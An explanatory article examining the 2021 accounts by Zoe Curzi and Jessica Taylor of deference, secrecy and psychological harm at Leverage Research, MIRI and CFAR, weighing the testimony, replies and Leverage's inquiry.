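# The 2021 Accounts of Cult-Like Dynamics and Deference at Leverage Research, MIRI and CFAR

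## The three organisations and how the accounts came to be written

In October 2021 two former employees of small research organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area published long accounts of their time there. Zoe Curzi wrote about Leverage Research, an institute that hoped to improve the world by first understanding the human mind. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), responded within days with *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches reasoning in workshops. Both writers described pressure to accept the beliefs of admired leaders, and their accounts set off a long argument about what had happened and whose judgement people should trust.

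The three organisations drew on two overlapping movements. The rationality community grew up around LessWrong, a web forum whose founding texts are the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good.

### Leverage, MIRI and CFAR

Geoff Anders, a philosopher with a doctorate from Rutgers, founded Leverage in 2011. *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0*, a long work of journalism by Laurenson from 2026, reports that Anders told the software billionaire Jaan Tallinn that the world's worst problems persisted more from a lack of insight into human behaviour than from a lack of money or technology. Tallinn gave $100,000, and the investor Peter Thiel later gave several times that. Staff could study almost anything they liked, but nearly all of them spent hours examining and trying to change their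 own minds. They worked from a four-storey apartment building in Oakland. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, a 2021 post by the pseudonymous BayAreaHuman, estimates that perhaps half the members also lived there.

Sister projects formed around the institute, including Paradigm Academy, a for-profit training company, and the cryptocurrency business now called Reserve. "Leverage 1.0" refers to the institute and these projects together from 2011 until 2019, when Anders broke up the group and most of the staff left. "Leverage 2.0" is the smaller organisation that kept the name and turned to early stage science, the study of how discoveries happen in fields that do not yet have settled theories or instruments.

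MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, is Yudkowsky's organisation. It studies how to make very capable AI systems safe, and much of its work in the years the accounts cover was mathematical. Taylor worked there from 2015 to 2017 and contributed to logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

CFAR's main product was a workshop of about four days that taught people to notice their own errors and change their habits. CFAR had a very small staff. In the LessWrong thread *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*, a former staff member listed six people working there full time when the writer and one other recruit arrived in October 2015.

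CFAR also found people for MIRI, though the share of its work devoted to this changed over time. Its staff explained in October 2021 that from 2015 to 2018 most of their effort went into ordinary workshops. They looked for participants who might suit MIRI and ran a few programmes, such as the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, to steer promising people there. Between 2018 and 2020, a newer series of workshops introducing computer scientists to the risks of AI became one of CFAR's main activities. MIRI paid the workshops' direct costs and lent researchers to help run them. When a commenter guessed that CFAR was about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI, Anna Salamon, who headed CFAR for much of the period, replied that this had been true for the last few years but no longer was. MIRI had dropped the research programmes it was hiring for.

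Leverage stood outside that pipeline but drew on the same people. Nevin Freeman, its fifth employee, came from LessWrong by way of a visiting fellowship at MIRI. As Taylor points out, Leverage had a fairly clear inside and outside, whereas CFAR had a series of events with different guest lists and many conversations that included people who did not work there. Some episodes in Taylor's account involve people who worked for neither MIRI nor CFAR, which makes it harder to say which organisation, if either, was responsible.

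All three organisations still exist in 2026. Anders runs Leverage 2.0 with a much smaller staff who do not live together. Since 2024, MIRI has put policy work and public warnings about superhuman AI ahead of technical research. After several quiet years, CFAR announced in 2025 that it would resume its main workshops.

### Debugging, charting and bodywork

Programmers debug code by looking for the fault that causes a bad result. In these circles, "debugging" came to mean a guided conversation in which one person describes something that holds them back, the other asks questions, and together they look for the belief or habit behind it and try to change it. People around MIRI and CFAR mostly used techniques from CFAR's workshops.

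Leverage had its own method, charting, which was based on Anders's Connection Theory. The theory holds that everything a person does or believes, however self-defeating it looks, serves that person's basic goals in some way. If so, people can write down the logic behind a bad habit. The person being charted introspects and reports to a partner, and the two draw boxes for beliefs and actions, with arrows showing how each depends on the others, until they reach a belief that seems to sustain the habit. Then they examine that belief.

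Freeman described one such session to Laurenson. He had always felt very uncomfortable walking past people on the street. He focused on the discomfort, talked through what he noticed with a colleague, and traced the feeling to beliefs about how society labels some people as creepy. The two judged these beliefs irrational and went over them in detail until Freeman felt they had changed. He recalled waves of tingling and relaxation, then a sudden calm, and said he was noticeably less anxious in public afterwards.

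BayAreaHuman groups charting with several existing talking therapies. Freeman felt better, and the pair took this as a sign that they had found the right belief. But a long, sympathetic conversation about being thought creepy might have brought the same relief even if their account of the cause was wrong.

At Leverage, "bodywork" meant sessions of touch or near-touch intended to produce psychological change. The word can simply mean massage, but BayAreaHuman thought the descriptions sounded closer to "energy work". Bodywork became a major part of the psychology programme in 2017 under a visiting lecturer who, Laurenson reports, could not or would not describe his methods in terms that others understood. Staff later combined it with charting. One colleague charted the subject while another touched the subject's body and tried to "read" it, sometimes proposing ideas the subject had been unaware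 of. A subject can compare a line in an ordinary chart with their own experience and reject it, but has much less basis for judging an idea that someone else has sensed by touch.

### Deference and high-demand groups

Deference means adopting a belief because someone else holds it, without judging the reasons for it. People do this often, usually with good reason. A patient will do better to accept a radiologist's reading of a scan than to interpret the scan alone. Deference is reasonable when the other person knows more about the question, when there is some way to tell that they do, such as a track record or results that outsiders can check, and when one can stop deferring without being punished.

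It can also mislead a group whose members all behave sensibly. If ten people expect human-level AI within fifteen years because each of them heard it from the same researcher, a newcomer who counts ten informed opinions is counting that researcher's opinion ten times.

Deference is a particular problem in debugging, because the question is what goes on in one person's mind, and that person usually knows it best. The person doing the debugging may be skilled, but if they can dismiss objections as defensiveness, the person being debugged has little basis left for disagreeing. According to BayAreaHuman, the person doing the debugging at Leverage could also be the one who assessed the other's job performance.

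Such worries led people to ask whether Leverage or MIRI was a cult. Michael Langone, a psychologist and long-time director of the International Cultic Studies Association (ICSA), writes in *What counselors should know about cultic dynamics* (2019) that "cult" has no universally accepted definition and that some people prefer "high-demand group". A high-demand group asks for unusual commitment from its members and exercises unusual control over their lives. BayAreaHuman chose this term because they considered it more specific than "cult", and invited readers to compare Leverage with ICSA's list of characteristics.

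*Characteristics Associated with Cultic Groups* (Langone, 2015) has a version of that list with fifteen characteristics. Members treat the leader's beliefs as law, and the group discourages or punishes doubt. The group claims a special status, perhaps a mission to save humanity. The leader answers to no outside authority. Members give excessive time to the group, live or socialise only with one another, and cut ties with family and friends. The most loyal members cannot imagine a life outside the group.

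Langone warns, with good reason, that this list is neither a "cult scale" nor a definitive checklist. It has no weights or threshold, so nobody can say whether six matches out of fifteen is a lot. Words like "excessively" and "inordinate" leave whoever fills it in to judge how much is too much. Some items also fit respectable institutions. Many start-ups take up most of their employees' time, and any organisation that works to prevent human extinction believes it is on a mission to save humanity, whether or not it is right about the danger.

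More basically, most of the items describe how a group is set up rather than whether its members are harmed. BayAreaHuman knew former members of Leverage 1.0 who felt severely harmed and others who thought it a deeply worthwhile experiment, yet the organisation's score was the same for all of them. A group could also match almost none of the items and still hurt people through one bad practice. The list can suggest where to look, such as at how a group treats dissent or what people lose by leaving.

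### From September 2021 to April 2022

People had been writing about Leverage under pseudonyms for years before Curzi used her own name. One person, who had spent a couple of months there in 2014, said in the LessWrong thread on Curzi's essay that they had written a 2018 post on the "basic facts" and had stayed anonymous to avoid trouble with friends who were more involved. They also reported that as soon as they began commenting openly in October 2021, they received an email passing on Anders's guess that they had written the 2018 post.

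The sequence that led to the two accounts began with BayAreaHuman's post, which the Effective Altruism Forum's *Leverage Research* page dates to 24 September 2021. Leverage 2.0 was then seeking money from people interested in the causes of scientific and economic progress, and BayAreaHuman thought they should know what Leverage's old acquaintances knew. Three days later Larissa Rowe, writing for Leverage, published an update on its history and recent work. Curzi's essay, more than eight thousand words long, appeared on Medium on 13 October. It was the first detailed public description of life at Leverage 1.0.

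The writer Aella commented on Curzi's essay that established rationalist communities had excellent norms that prevented this sort of thing. Taylor thought this was definitely false, and the comment prompted her to write her own post. The post, which was up by 17 October, argued that most of what people found bad at Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR. She wrote that she had kept quiet until then largely out of fear, and that the friendly reception of Curzi's essay on LessWrong made it easier to speak.

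Anders and Salamon discussed the matter on 23 October, and a transcript of their conversation appeared on 8 November. Two more long essays followed in December. In one, Cathleen, a former Leverage employee who published under her first name, defended much of the organisation's work. The other was Taylor's "Occupational Infohazards", published on 18 December. An infohazard is a piece of information that does damage by being known. Leverage published the report of its own inquiry in April 2022.

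### The kinds of evidence

Curzi, Taylor and Cathleen each wrote about what they had lived through, and there is no better source on what it was like to be there. But one person sees only part of an organisation, and later experience affects how they remember it. Curzi's and Taylor's October accounts are also not fully independent. Taylor worked through Curzi's essay point by point and said that having another account to hand helped prompt her memory. Some of their agreement on themes may therefore come from Curzi's choice of headings, though this matters less for the particular events that Taylor reports.

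BayAreaHuman's post is second-hand. Its author never worked at Leverage but befriended a few members between 2016 and 2018, and included only what was widely known among people on the edges of the organisation, leaving out anything that came from a single informant. But readers cannot trace any of the claims to a witness, and even widely known claims may have come from two or three talkative people. The author later rewrote the item on Anders's relationships with employees, referred readers to Rowe's reply, and almost regretted including the item.

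Replies from colleagues can correct factual errors that outsiders would miss. But many of the people who replied had friendships, jobs or reputations at stake, on one side or the other, and those with the most to lose may have written nothing. A colleague who saw no pressure may have worked on another team or in another year.

Leverage's inquiry had better access to people and records than any commenter had. Its weakness is that Anders ran it, even though his own conduct was part of what it had to examine.

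The journalist Laurenson interviewed many former members, including Anders, and employed professional fact-checkers. Fact-checking can establish that a source gave an account and that dates and documents fit it, but it can do little to settle what was said in a private conversation in 2018 that two people remember differently in 2024. Curzi declined to comment. Laurenson is open about her closeness to several sources, one of whom asked her to give a toast at his wedding, and about spiritual beliefs that make her more willing than most reporters to take Leverage's stranger claims seriously. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which helped pay for her reporting, had also given Leverage $80,000 by June 2022. Her investigation covers only Leverage, so Taylor's account of MIRI and CFAR and the replies to it can't be checked against similar reporting.

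## What the evidence shows about Leverage Research

Curzi described a group that held Anders in awe. She reported hearing that he was "the best philosopher who's ever lived", better even than Kant. Members expected to save the world, she said, with a plan that included gaining control of the US government. The group experimented on its own members until some of them feared one another's minds. Supervisors debugged subordinates whom they also lived with or funded. People who left signed what she called an unofficial NDA (non-disclosure agreement), promising not to speak badly of the organisation.

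In passages that Laurenson quotes, Curzi recalled "many months of near constant terror at being mentally invaded". She prayed for hours most nights to be rid of "demons" she felt she had picked up from colleagues. She called this insane but wrote that she had felt real effects. Afterwards she recognised in herself symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder and many symptoms from a list of "Post-Cult After-Effects".

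Only Curzi can report on her own terror and its aftermath. Plenty of other people were in a position to know about the rest.

### Anders and the plan to save the world

The person who visited Leverage for a couple of months in 2014 confirmed much of the first part. In the *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research* thread, this visitor recalled a dogma that human nature was almost arbitrarily changeable. Staff planned to study how to change their own psychology, turn themselves into people like Elon Musk, and take over the world. They thought this would work because they saw Anders as a legendary theorist whose Connection Theory had "solved psychology".

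BayAreaHuman, whose friends were at Leverage a few years later, gave much the same account in *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*. Members aimed to take over US or global governance, and many considered Anders one of the best theorists in the world. They also thought no other organisation had a plan that could possibly work. Curzi calls this last belief a "rarity narrative", in which one's own group is among the very few able to save the world.

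In a long reply to BayAreaHuman, an anonymous former employee said they had felt no pressure to believe any of it. They gave money to other charities while working at Leverage, were hopeful about MIRI, and understood Leverage's mission as improving the world through social science. In 2019, Larissa Rowe similarly described Leverage to effective altruists as a small community that had experimented with early stage research, studied the social sciences and run ad hoc projects.

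Both pictures could be accurate. Leverage 1.0 had almost 45 people at its peak, spread over several organisations, and a belief can be widespread in one circle of friends but barely reach another. But the 2014 visitor, BayAreaHuman and Curzi met Leverage in different years and through different people, and all three formed the same impression of how members saw Anders. The praise Curzi heard was therefore probably not just one colleague's eccentric opinion. This doesn't show that Anders deserved the praise, and a commenter who thought him very smart and nimble couldn't name a major philosophical breakthrough of his.

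### Debugging by people with power

BayAreaHuman described the trainer as both manager and therapist, which closely matches Curzi's complaint. Rowe, replying for Leverage, called the description inaccurate. She wrote that nobody ever had to undergo charting or debugging to get or keep a job, and that people with no interest in it studied other things. The anonymous former employee agreed, writing that in their experience trainers did not assess performance or decide who stayed on the payroll, and that people could switch trainers or go without one. But the former employee allowed for an exception in two smaller training groups, which they had not belonged to, where members seemed to train one another as a matter of course.

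Laurenson reports that in 2016 recruiters gave all candidates a warning from Leverage's internal handbook that everyone who joined should expect serious emotional challenges from self-improvement. They then listed apparent side effects of the techniques, including severe depression, paranoia and nightmares. The warning counts in Leverage's favour, but an organisation has little reason to give it to every candidate if working on one's own mind is optional. Rowe may be right that no rule required this work, but most recruits could still have assumed they would take part.

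Members could also lose a good deal by saying no. According to Laurenson, many lived in buildings that Leverage's leaders controlled, and those from abroad had visas that depended on their jobs. Rowe confirmed that Anders had three long-term consensual relationships with women employed by Leverage or its affiliates, and that Leverage had no policy on who could date whom. Anders later told Laurenson, in tears, that "the worst thing I've done" was hiding a romance with one colleague from another he was already involved with. Many members believed that his romantic choices affected who received the organisation's resources.

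Timing explains some of the disagreement. A former Paradigm employee objected to the label "high-demand group" because, in his time, people complained of having too much freedom and often skipped the few mandatory meetings. Someone replied that this had changed around 2017. The former employee agreed that this might be right, because the project had begun to split into subgroups, some with stronger requirements, while he was away building Reserve. He concluded that he was not a reliable witness for the later years, which are the ones Curzi's account mostly covers.

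### The agreement on leaving

The exit agreement is the easiest of Curzi's claims to check, because a document exists. Commenters in the *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* thread noted her passage about it early on, and one asked to see the wording. According to a later commenter who quoted it, the agreement's first commitment was to "be generally positive about each other". This is vaguer than a ban on criticism, but someone who hopes to keep their friends, and perhaps needs a reference, may hold back even criticism that the wording might allow.

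Curzi wrote that Anders asked her at least three times to sign, telling her each time that everyone else had. A commenter compared this with an email in which Matthew Fallshaw, a board member of Paradigm, told former members that just over half of them had signed. The commenter also knew of another person who had refused. If Curzi remembered correctly, what Anders told her was false, although some people on Fallshaw's list had probably never been asked.

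The agreement also makes former members' years of near silence harder to interpret. The anonymous former employee decided to write after a friend remarked that no ex-member had ever defended Leverage on the posts attacking it, which the friend took as agreement with the attacks. Others could equally have read the lack of public complaints as contentment. Whatever they thought, people had reasons to keep quiet if they had promised to be positive and, like this writer, had received hate mail for their association with Leverage.

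### Intention research and the fear of invasion

The 2014 visitor never heard talk of demons, which fits other evidence that the work that led to such talk began in 2017. Leverage called this work intention research, the study of subtle nonverbal influence between people. It grew out of attempts to understand and reproduce surprising effects from bodywork and energy healing. Researchers came to think that a person's "intention", meaning what they expect to happen, partly determines what they convey to and pick up from others nonverbally.

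By 2018 some members reported vivid mental images that seemed to have a will of their own. They called these "intention objects", and some people in Curzi's working group used the word "demon". Members of at least two groups concluded that certain objects were contagious. The months of suspicion that followed became known as the Intention War.

Tee Barnett, who spent time in Curzi's group, told Laurenson that colleagues said he was passing objects to them without meaning to, "sort of like a germ", and that they could sense this whether or not he could. When they asked him to stop seeing a good friend, he refused and left the group. Barnett found some of the group's cleansing meditations helpful and remains curious about the subject, so his account is unlikely to come from hostility. It shows that people around Curzi acted on her fear of invasion, and that this fear could cut members off from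 friends on evidence they had no way to examine.

Leverage has since accepted part of this, acknowledging in its April 2022 write-up that intention research had caused some negative psychological and psychosomatic effects and contributed to a significant rise in social tension before the 2019 break-up.

Leverage's leaders had warnings well before then. On 4 July 2018 Emily Crotteau, one of the main bodywork practitioners, called a meeting about safety. She brought a list of ill effects she had seen, including bad headaches, fever, nausea and an inability to be around people. Her colleagues added panic attacks, paralysis, tinnitus and rashes. Crotteau was horrified and recommended slowing the research down.

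Anders rebuked her soon afterwards, and the two give different reasons. Crotteau recalled him suggesting that she had done something bad by making others less willing to experiment. Anders told Laurenson he believed Crotteau and her friends were trying to "monopolize" bodywork. Laurenson also infers a link to funding, because bodywork impressed funders quickly and Anders had promised Peter Thiel in 2017 that within three years Leverage would find or create ten "masters", people who excelled at a discipline. Even if Anders was right about Crotteau's motives, that would do little to justify the rebuke, since her colleagues had just added to her list from their own observations, and the research and hiring both continued.

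The status of master may have made such warnings harder to act on. Four men held it, including Anders and the visiting lecturer who taught bodywork. A former member described a "halo" around them and a shared blind spot about their character, and it was difficult to give them negative feedback. This deference was damaging because the people best placed to notice that a master's methods were hurting someone felt least able to tell him.

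### Leverage's replies and its inquiry

When Curzi's essay appeared, Geoff Anders called it "basically honest", wrote that he was "deeply sorry" that anyone had had such bad experiences, and said that he did not plan to push back. His response lends the essay some credibility, since he had more reason than anyone to dispute it. In a longer letter he offered to reimburse former employees for therapy, promised to publish more about intention research, and named intermediaries for people who did not trust him. He also announced that Leverage would publicly dissociate itself from the rationality community.

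Cathleen, Leverage's former head of operations, gave the fullest defence in December. She wrote that what looked from outside like "unproductive delusion" had been intentional and well-managed exploration. She said it had produced theories of the mind that many members considered groundbreaking, and she thought it remarkable that a small group without formal training had discovered so much in a few years. She did not deny that people had suffered, but she attributed much of the pain to the conflict before the break-up and to the break-up itself, when some people lost their friends, income and life plans all at once. Her essay is good evidence that a senior member could live through the same events as Curzi and still find the project worthwhile, but her confidence in the discoveries doesn't establish that they were real.

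Fallshaw, who led the inquiry that followed, was a Paradigm board member and so, like Anders, not an outsider. According to a summary on the *Leverage Research* page, he contacted 45 current and former team members and interviewed 15. Almost all of the 15 reported positive or strongly positive experiences overall, though most also described very difficult periods. A small minority were unsure whether the good outweighed the bad. Interviewees disagreed with Curzi's overall picture of Leverage, but most believed that she was honestly describing her own experience and that others had been through something similar. By the inquiry's estimate, three to five of about 43 members may have had very negative experiences overall, particularly between 2017 and 2019.

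That would be roughly one member in ten, and probably a larger share of those who worked on intention research. The estimate is also shaky, because two-thirds of the people Fallshaw contacted gave no interview, and those who felt most hurt had the least reason to confide in a board member of an organisation they blamed. A commenter who otherwise admired the report wrote that people with largely negative experiences had declined to talk to the investigators, and that this suggested a loss of trust the report played down.

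Some who did take part in the inquiry were bitterly disappointed. Crotteau and James Dama, a former member of the psychology team, told Laurenson that they had hoped to hold the organisation to account and now felt that the inquiry had "whitewashed" Leverage 1.0. Their disappointment is understandable, because the conclusion Laurenson quotes attributes many of the bad experiences to the "challenges" of an unusual and emotionally intense project. Crotteau had objected more specifically to being rebuked by the head of the organisation after she recommended slowing down.

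The public testimony has selection problems. After Curzi's essay appeared, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and several others offered a $100,000 bounty for information about Leverage, at first only for negative information but later for positive accounts too. A commenter also reported that someone had emailed friends of Leverage, calling BayAreaHuman's post an unwarranted attack and urging them to fill the thread with good experiences. The number of positive and negative comments is therefore a very poor guide to how many members were harmed, though neither effort makes any single account false.

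### Disputes over Laurenson's article

Laurenson's article is the best single source on the final two years, but she has ties to some of the people in it. She gave a toast at her friend Dama's 2024 wedding to Crotteau, and the couple are two of her main witnesses to the harm. A coaching programme that Crotteau founded with Barnett has also featured Laurenson as a creator. Laurenson still sided largely with Curzi's critics on two of Curzi's most striking claims, though one might expect these ties to tilt the article against Anders.

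Curzi wrote that members held "séances". Some of her former colleagues admitted to Laurenson that they had used the word but felt that Curzi had misrepresented the activity. None of them describes on the record what took place, so the evidence shows little more than that members used the word.

Curzi also wrote that she believed at least one person had suffered a "full-on psychic break" from the work. Laurenson took this to mean a psychotic break and contacted the person Curzi most likely had in mind. That person denied having had one and said they had communicated strangely because that was normal in the group at the time. Their boss recalled them doing their job normally throughout. Laurenson found nobody who claimed that a professional had diagnosed a psychotic break at Leverage, and concluded that there was little evidence of any.

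Habryka disagreed strongly. He had interned at Leverage and later worked alongside it while at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), and he wrote on Twitter that multiple people there had clearly had what he would call psychotic breaks. This was a layman's judgement, and he gave no details. But the lack of a diagnosis is only weak evidence that nobody had a psychotic break, since a group that treats screaming and convulsions as side effects of research may never send anyone to a psychiatrist. The denial is stronger evidence, but it covers one person, and Laurenson had to guess who that was.

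Habryka also thought the article was "mediocre", though almost everything in it was literally true. He said it put its emphasis in the wrong places and contained a few dramatic errors. He claimed that Leverage had tried to place spies in other organisations and take over CEA, and that its staff had told many straightforward lies, all of which the article left out. He also complained that readers would think Leverage had stumbled on ancient magic and fallen apart through nobody's fault. The claim about spies remains an allegation. Rowe had dismissed similar stories some years earlier, joking that they made her life seem more exciting than it was.

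His complaint about magic is partly fair. Laurenson ends by quoting *Hamlet* on the limits of philosophy, and she leaves open whether the strange effects were real, a question Leverage could have partly answered. But she also reports decisions by named people, including the rebuke and the hidden romance.

### How secrecy removed outside checks

BayAreaHuman wrote that members signed agreements that barred them from publishing almost anything, and that one acquaintance received a stern reprimand for starting an unrelated personal blog. In Rowe's milder account, staff needed permission to put long pieces online from 2012 to 2016, and an approval team granted most requests. Afterwards, Rowe wrote, they could publish freely on anything unconnected with their work. Even by Rowe's account, outsiders saw little of the psychology research while it was going on.

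In *Research Deprioritizing External Communication* (2022), Jeff Kaufman, an effective altruist who knew several of Leverage's first members from Boston, argued that the research went wrong when Leverage stopped prioritising communication with outsiders. He suggested that it had lost interest in publishing after Connection Theory met a cool reception. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Cathleen's *In Defense of Attempting Hard Things* (2021) recalled that Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the organisation that became MIRI, had welcomed Leverage to the forum but raised concerns about its methods and theory. After Leverage lost interest in publishing, Kaufman argued, members lived and worked together, developed their own vocabulary, and soon felt that outsiders lacked the background to judge their work. They moved faster as a result, but could no longer tell whether their discoveries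 were new or useful. Kaufman had read the research that Anders later published and found nothing in it that matched Cathleen's description.

Larissa Rowe replied that researchers can get feedback without publishing. She cited the Manhattan Project, which worked in secret, and early investigators of electricity, who learned directly from the phenomena and often shared little until they had a complete theory or a new instrument. She said people at Leverage 1.0 had relied for feedback on their own experiences, their teammates' views, workshops and coaching. She agreed that Leverage should have communicated more, but for reasons other than getting feedback.

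When another commenter raised the Manhattan Project, Kaufman answered that its scientists were building physical things, which makes it much harder to misjudge progress. The project had also recruited a very large share of the world's experts, who could criticise one another. Relief like Freeman's after charting is a less clear sign of progress than a working bomb, because it can have several causes.

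Anders had an argument for trusting experience anyway. On a walk with Tyler Alterman, a colleague trained in cognitive science, he asked Alterman to imagine taking a pill and floating off the ground for five minutes, then taking another and floating again. Anders asked whether he would need a controlled trial to know that the pills worked. He would not, but only because people never float otherwise. Moods, headaches and mental images come and go all the time, and colleagues who live together have many ordinary ways of influencing one another.

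In 2018, when colleagues began standing several feet from a person, holding up a hand and trying to "read" information, Freeman asked them to put the person on the other side of a wall and say whether anyone was there. A simple version of this test would have taken an afternoon. An assistant tosses a coin out of the reader's hearing to decide whether the subject stands behind the wall or leaves, and the reader guesses which. Over twenty rounds, someone who is guessing will get about ten right, and will get fifteen or more right only about 2% of the time. A reader who can sense a person at a distance should do much better than chance, but one who has unknowingly relied on posture, breathing or facial expression should not, because the wall hides all three.

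Colleagues brought Freeman examples that they considered proof, but none satisfied him because he could always think of another way they might have got the information. He still believes that they were investigating something real. The group could have applied the same scrutiny to the claims about contagion. Two people who said they could sense intention objects could each have written down, without conferring, which of ten colleagues were carrying one. If their lists matched no better than chance, the group would have had no grounds for asking Barnett to give up a friend.

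Failure behind the wall would not have refuted every claim, because Leverage's later explanation, that people convey more than they realise through subtle nonverbal cues, predicts it. In *The Muscle-Readers, a Historical Sketch* (2023), on researchers who investigated stage thought-readers in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, Leverage wrote that the upper limit on what such cues can convey "remains unclear".

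Freeman's test needed neither publication nor outsiders, so Rowe is right that useful feedback can come from inside a group. But Freeman was one sceptical colleague, busy with a start-up, and the others could carry on without convincing him. They would have found it harder to ignore the same objection from every reader of a published paper.

Kaufman and Anders eventually bet on their disagreement. If, by October 2032, a Leverage paper based mainly on research from before 2019 has at least 100 citations from people who never worked there, Kaufman will give $100 to a charity Anders chooses. Otherwise Anders will give $100 to a charity Kaufman chooses.

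## Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI and CFAR, and her colleagues' replies

Much of what Curzi described sounded familiar to Jessica Taylor. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, she claimed that the two organisations had shared most of Leverage's faults from roughly 2017 to 2019. She left her research job at MIRI in June 2017, so she saw the start of that period as an employee and the rest as a member of the same social circle.

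Taylor preferred to rest her case on specifics rather than on the word "cult". When she joined MIRI, some people already suspected it was a cult, because its staff held unusual beliefs and thought the world's future depended on a small number of people, many of them colleagues. At the time she saw nothing wrong with that if the beliefs were reasonable. By 2021 she objected that the word made Leverage sound far worse than an ordinary company, when ordinary companies often damage their employees too.

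During 2017 Taylor had most of the after-effects on Curzi's list, and that autumn, three to four months after leaving MIRI, she had a psychotic break. She had taken psychedelics, partly to try to fix several deep mental problems at once, and then lost several nights of sleep. She came to believe that she was intrinsically evil and had destroyed parts of the world. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and was then severely depressed for months.

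Taylor also knew of at least three other psychiatric hospitalisations in the circle closest to MIRI and CFAR, and she mentioned an arrest and two suicides in the wider community. Some of these people had worked for MIRI, but others had never worked for either organisation. We can't tell from the numbers alone whether anyone's workplace was to blame, because nobody has said how large the circle was or how many such crises one would expect among young adults anyway. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, blamed the influence of one of MIRI's critics, and Taylor wrote *Occupational Infohazards* that December partly to answer him. Lopez later complained in *Adele Lopez's Shortform* that the community was blasé about how common psychosis was among its members, and that CFAR and other rationalist leaders had not responded appropriately.

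Nate Soares, who ran MIRI and had been Taylor's manager, replied to the October post. He thought she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them. But he recognised some of the conversations and felt she had misunderstood him, as he said she regularly did towards the end of her time at MIRI. They therefore disagree mostly about what people meant and how much pressure they applied.

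### Research secrecy at MIRI

Taylor wrote that MIRI became very secretive in 2017, and that many of her colleagues had secret projects she learned almost nothing about. She and other researchers were told not even to ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were supposed to ask an executive, who would connect people with similar projects. In December she identified the executive as Soares and added that a friend had called the rule a standard cult tactic for stopping victims from talking to each other.

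In the comments on *Occupational Infohazards*, Soares recalled that the policy started with the researchers, several of whom wanted to do closed research. Long discussions followed about whether a project could keep its results, its direction or even the names of the people on it private. He said he told staff to come to him if they had trouble, mainly because he wanted them to stop worrying about privacy and get back to work. In his view, only the default had changed, and Taylor could still publicise her own research with his full support. Taylor replied that she specifically remembered the rule coming from the top down at a meeting, and complaining about it. She also said that in a recent conversation Yudkowsky had not disputed that MIRI once had such a policy.

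These recollections are closer than they look, because Soares agrees that people did not have to reveal whether they were doing secret work, and a rule against asking follows quite easily from that. The comparison with cults is weaker. As one commenter pointed out, cults keep members apart so that they can't discuss how the group treats them, whereas MIRI's rule covered research. Also, nobody pressed Taylor to sign a promise of silence when she left, as Anders pressed Curzi to do.

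Taylor had a better objection to the secrecy, which was that staff and donors had to trust MIRI's leaders. MIRI asked a lot of them because it thought its work might matter enormously, but it withheld the research they would need to judge this, and much of its case for withholding it. Leverage had put outsiders in a similar position by not publishing its work on psychology, though MIRI had published mathematics in earlier years. In 2020 MIRI reported limited progress on the research directions it had begun in 2017. That doesn't prove that secrecy slowed the work, but secrecy did give outside critics little chance to help.

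Secrecy was also a strain on Taylor, who was asked to think about disasters that she could not freely discuss. She could recall only one attempt by MIRI's leaders to help her cope with this, when they referred her to Anna Salamon, the head of CFAR, for advice on how to keep secrets. Taylor did not go because she doubted that Salamon would put her interests first.

### Short timelines and a discouraged forecast

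AI timelines are estimates of when AI will match or exceed human ability across most tasks. At a conference in early 2017, Taylor heard another attendee joke about a "short timelines bug" going around. A prominent researcher was apparently persuading people that human-level AI was five to fifteen years away, and the leaders of MIRI and CFAR were shifting toward the same view. Taylor disagreed, and she described considerable efforts to convince her that she was wrong about the date and that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in general terms. One person in the community treated her doubts as a claim that she reasoned better than Yudkowsky.

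She also wanted to write a blog post estimating when AI would arrive. She wrote that people discouraged her, arguing that a real conversation about this among rationalists would make AI come sooner and so make it more dangerous. She later published similar forecasting work and invited readers to judge how dangerous that work was.

Taylor's colleagues were entitled to argue for short AI timelines, but by discouraging her from publishing a rival estimate, they made it harder for anyone to find a mistake in their own. Later progress in AI can't show whether they treated her fairly, because a forecast can be right even if people promote it too forcefully.

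Taylor connected this advice with her illness. She suggested it was no surprise that, after hearing for more than a year that a blog post might help destroy the world, she came to believe she could destroy it with subtle movements of her mind. This plausibly explains the content of her delusion. It explains much less well why she became psychotic at all, since people build delusions out of whatever surrounds them, and she had also taken drugs and gone without sleep.

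Taylor wrote in the December post that her job had included thinking about scenarios in which a future AI tortures enormous numbers of people, and that her belief that she had created hell was a natural extension of this work. Soares said that he had never thought about such fates in detail and had mentioned "hellscapes" only in passing, usually after someone else raised them. Taylor remembered him raising the subject himself and drawing a graph that showed an AI that almost shared human values as worse than one that shared none. Soares also said he had since learned that vivid talk of this kind might trigger psychotic episodes in people prone to them, which he considered a good reason to avoid it.

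They disagreed most sharply over another conversation. Taylor recalled Soares telling her that the pieces of a human-level AI were probably already out there, and that someone only had to put them together. He wouldn't say how, because he thought that would be dangerous, but he encouraged her to work it out herself. Taylor, who had a Stanford master's degree and had studied machine learning, thought this was a ridiculous thing to expect of her.

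Soares remembered an argument in which Taylor was confident that human-level AI would not arrive in their lifetimes. He replied in exasperation that, for all anyone knew, the missing insights were already in the published literature. He meant that nobody could be so confident without knowing what was missing. As for the assignment, he guessed that she had misread an exercise he had recommended for years, in which researchers would try every six months or so to write rough code for a safe AI, ignoring limits on computing power, to see where they got stuck. He had never believed that she could produce a design that worked.

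Soares's version better explains the request, since he would have had little reason to urge an employee to discover a design he thought too dangerous to explain. Taylor added his denial to her post but maintained that her interpretation had been reasonable at the time. It may have been, because people in the office did keep secrets and she had no way to tell an exasperated remark from a hint.

### The plan and the people who could carry it out

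Taylor compared Leverage's plan to save the world with one that Soares often discussed at MIRI. Soares thought people should start by imagining a future free of AI risk and work backwards to the steps that would produce it. In Taylor's example, an AI limited to narrow tasks designs nanotechnology, which researchers use to make a working emulation of a human mind. A small group that includes the emulated person could then take over the world.

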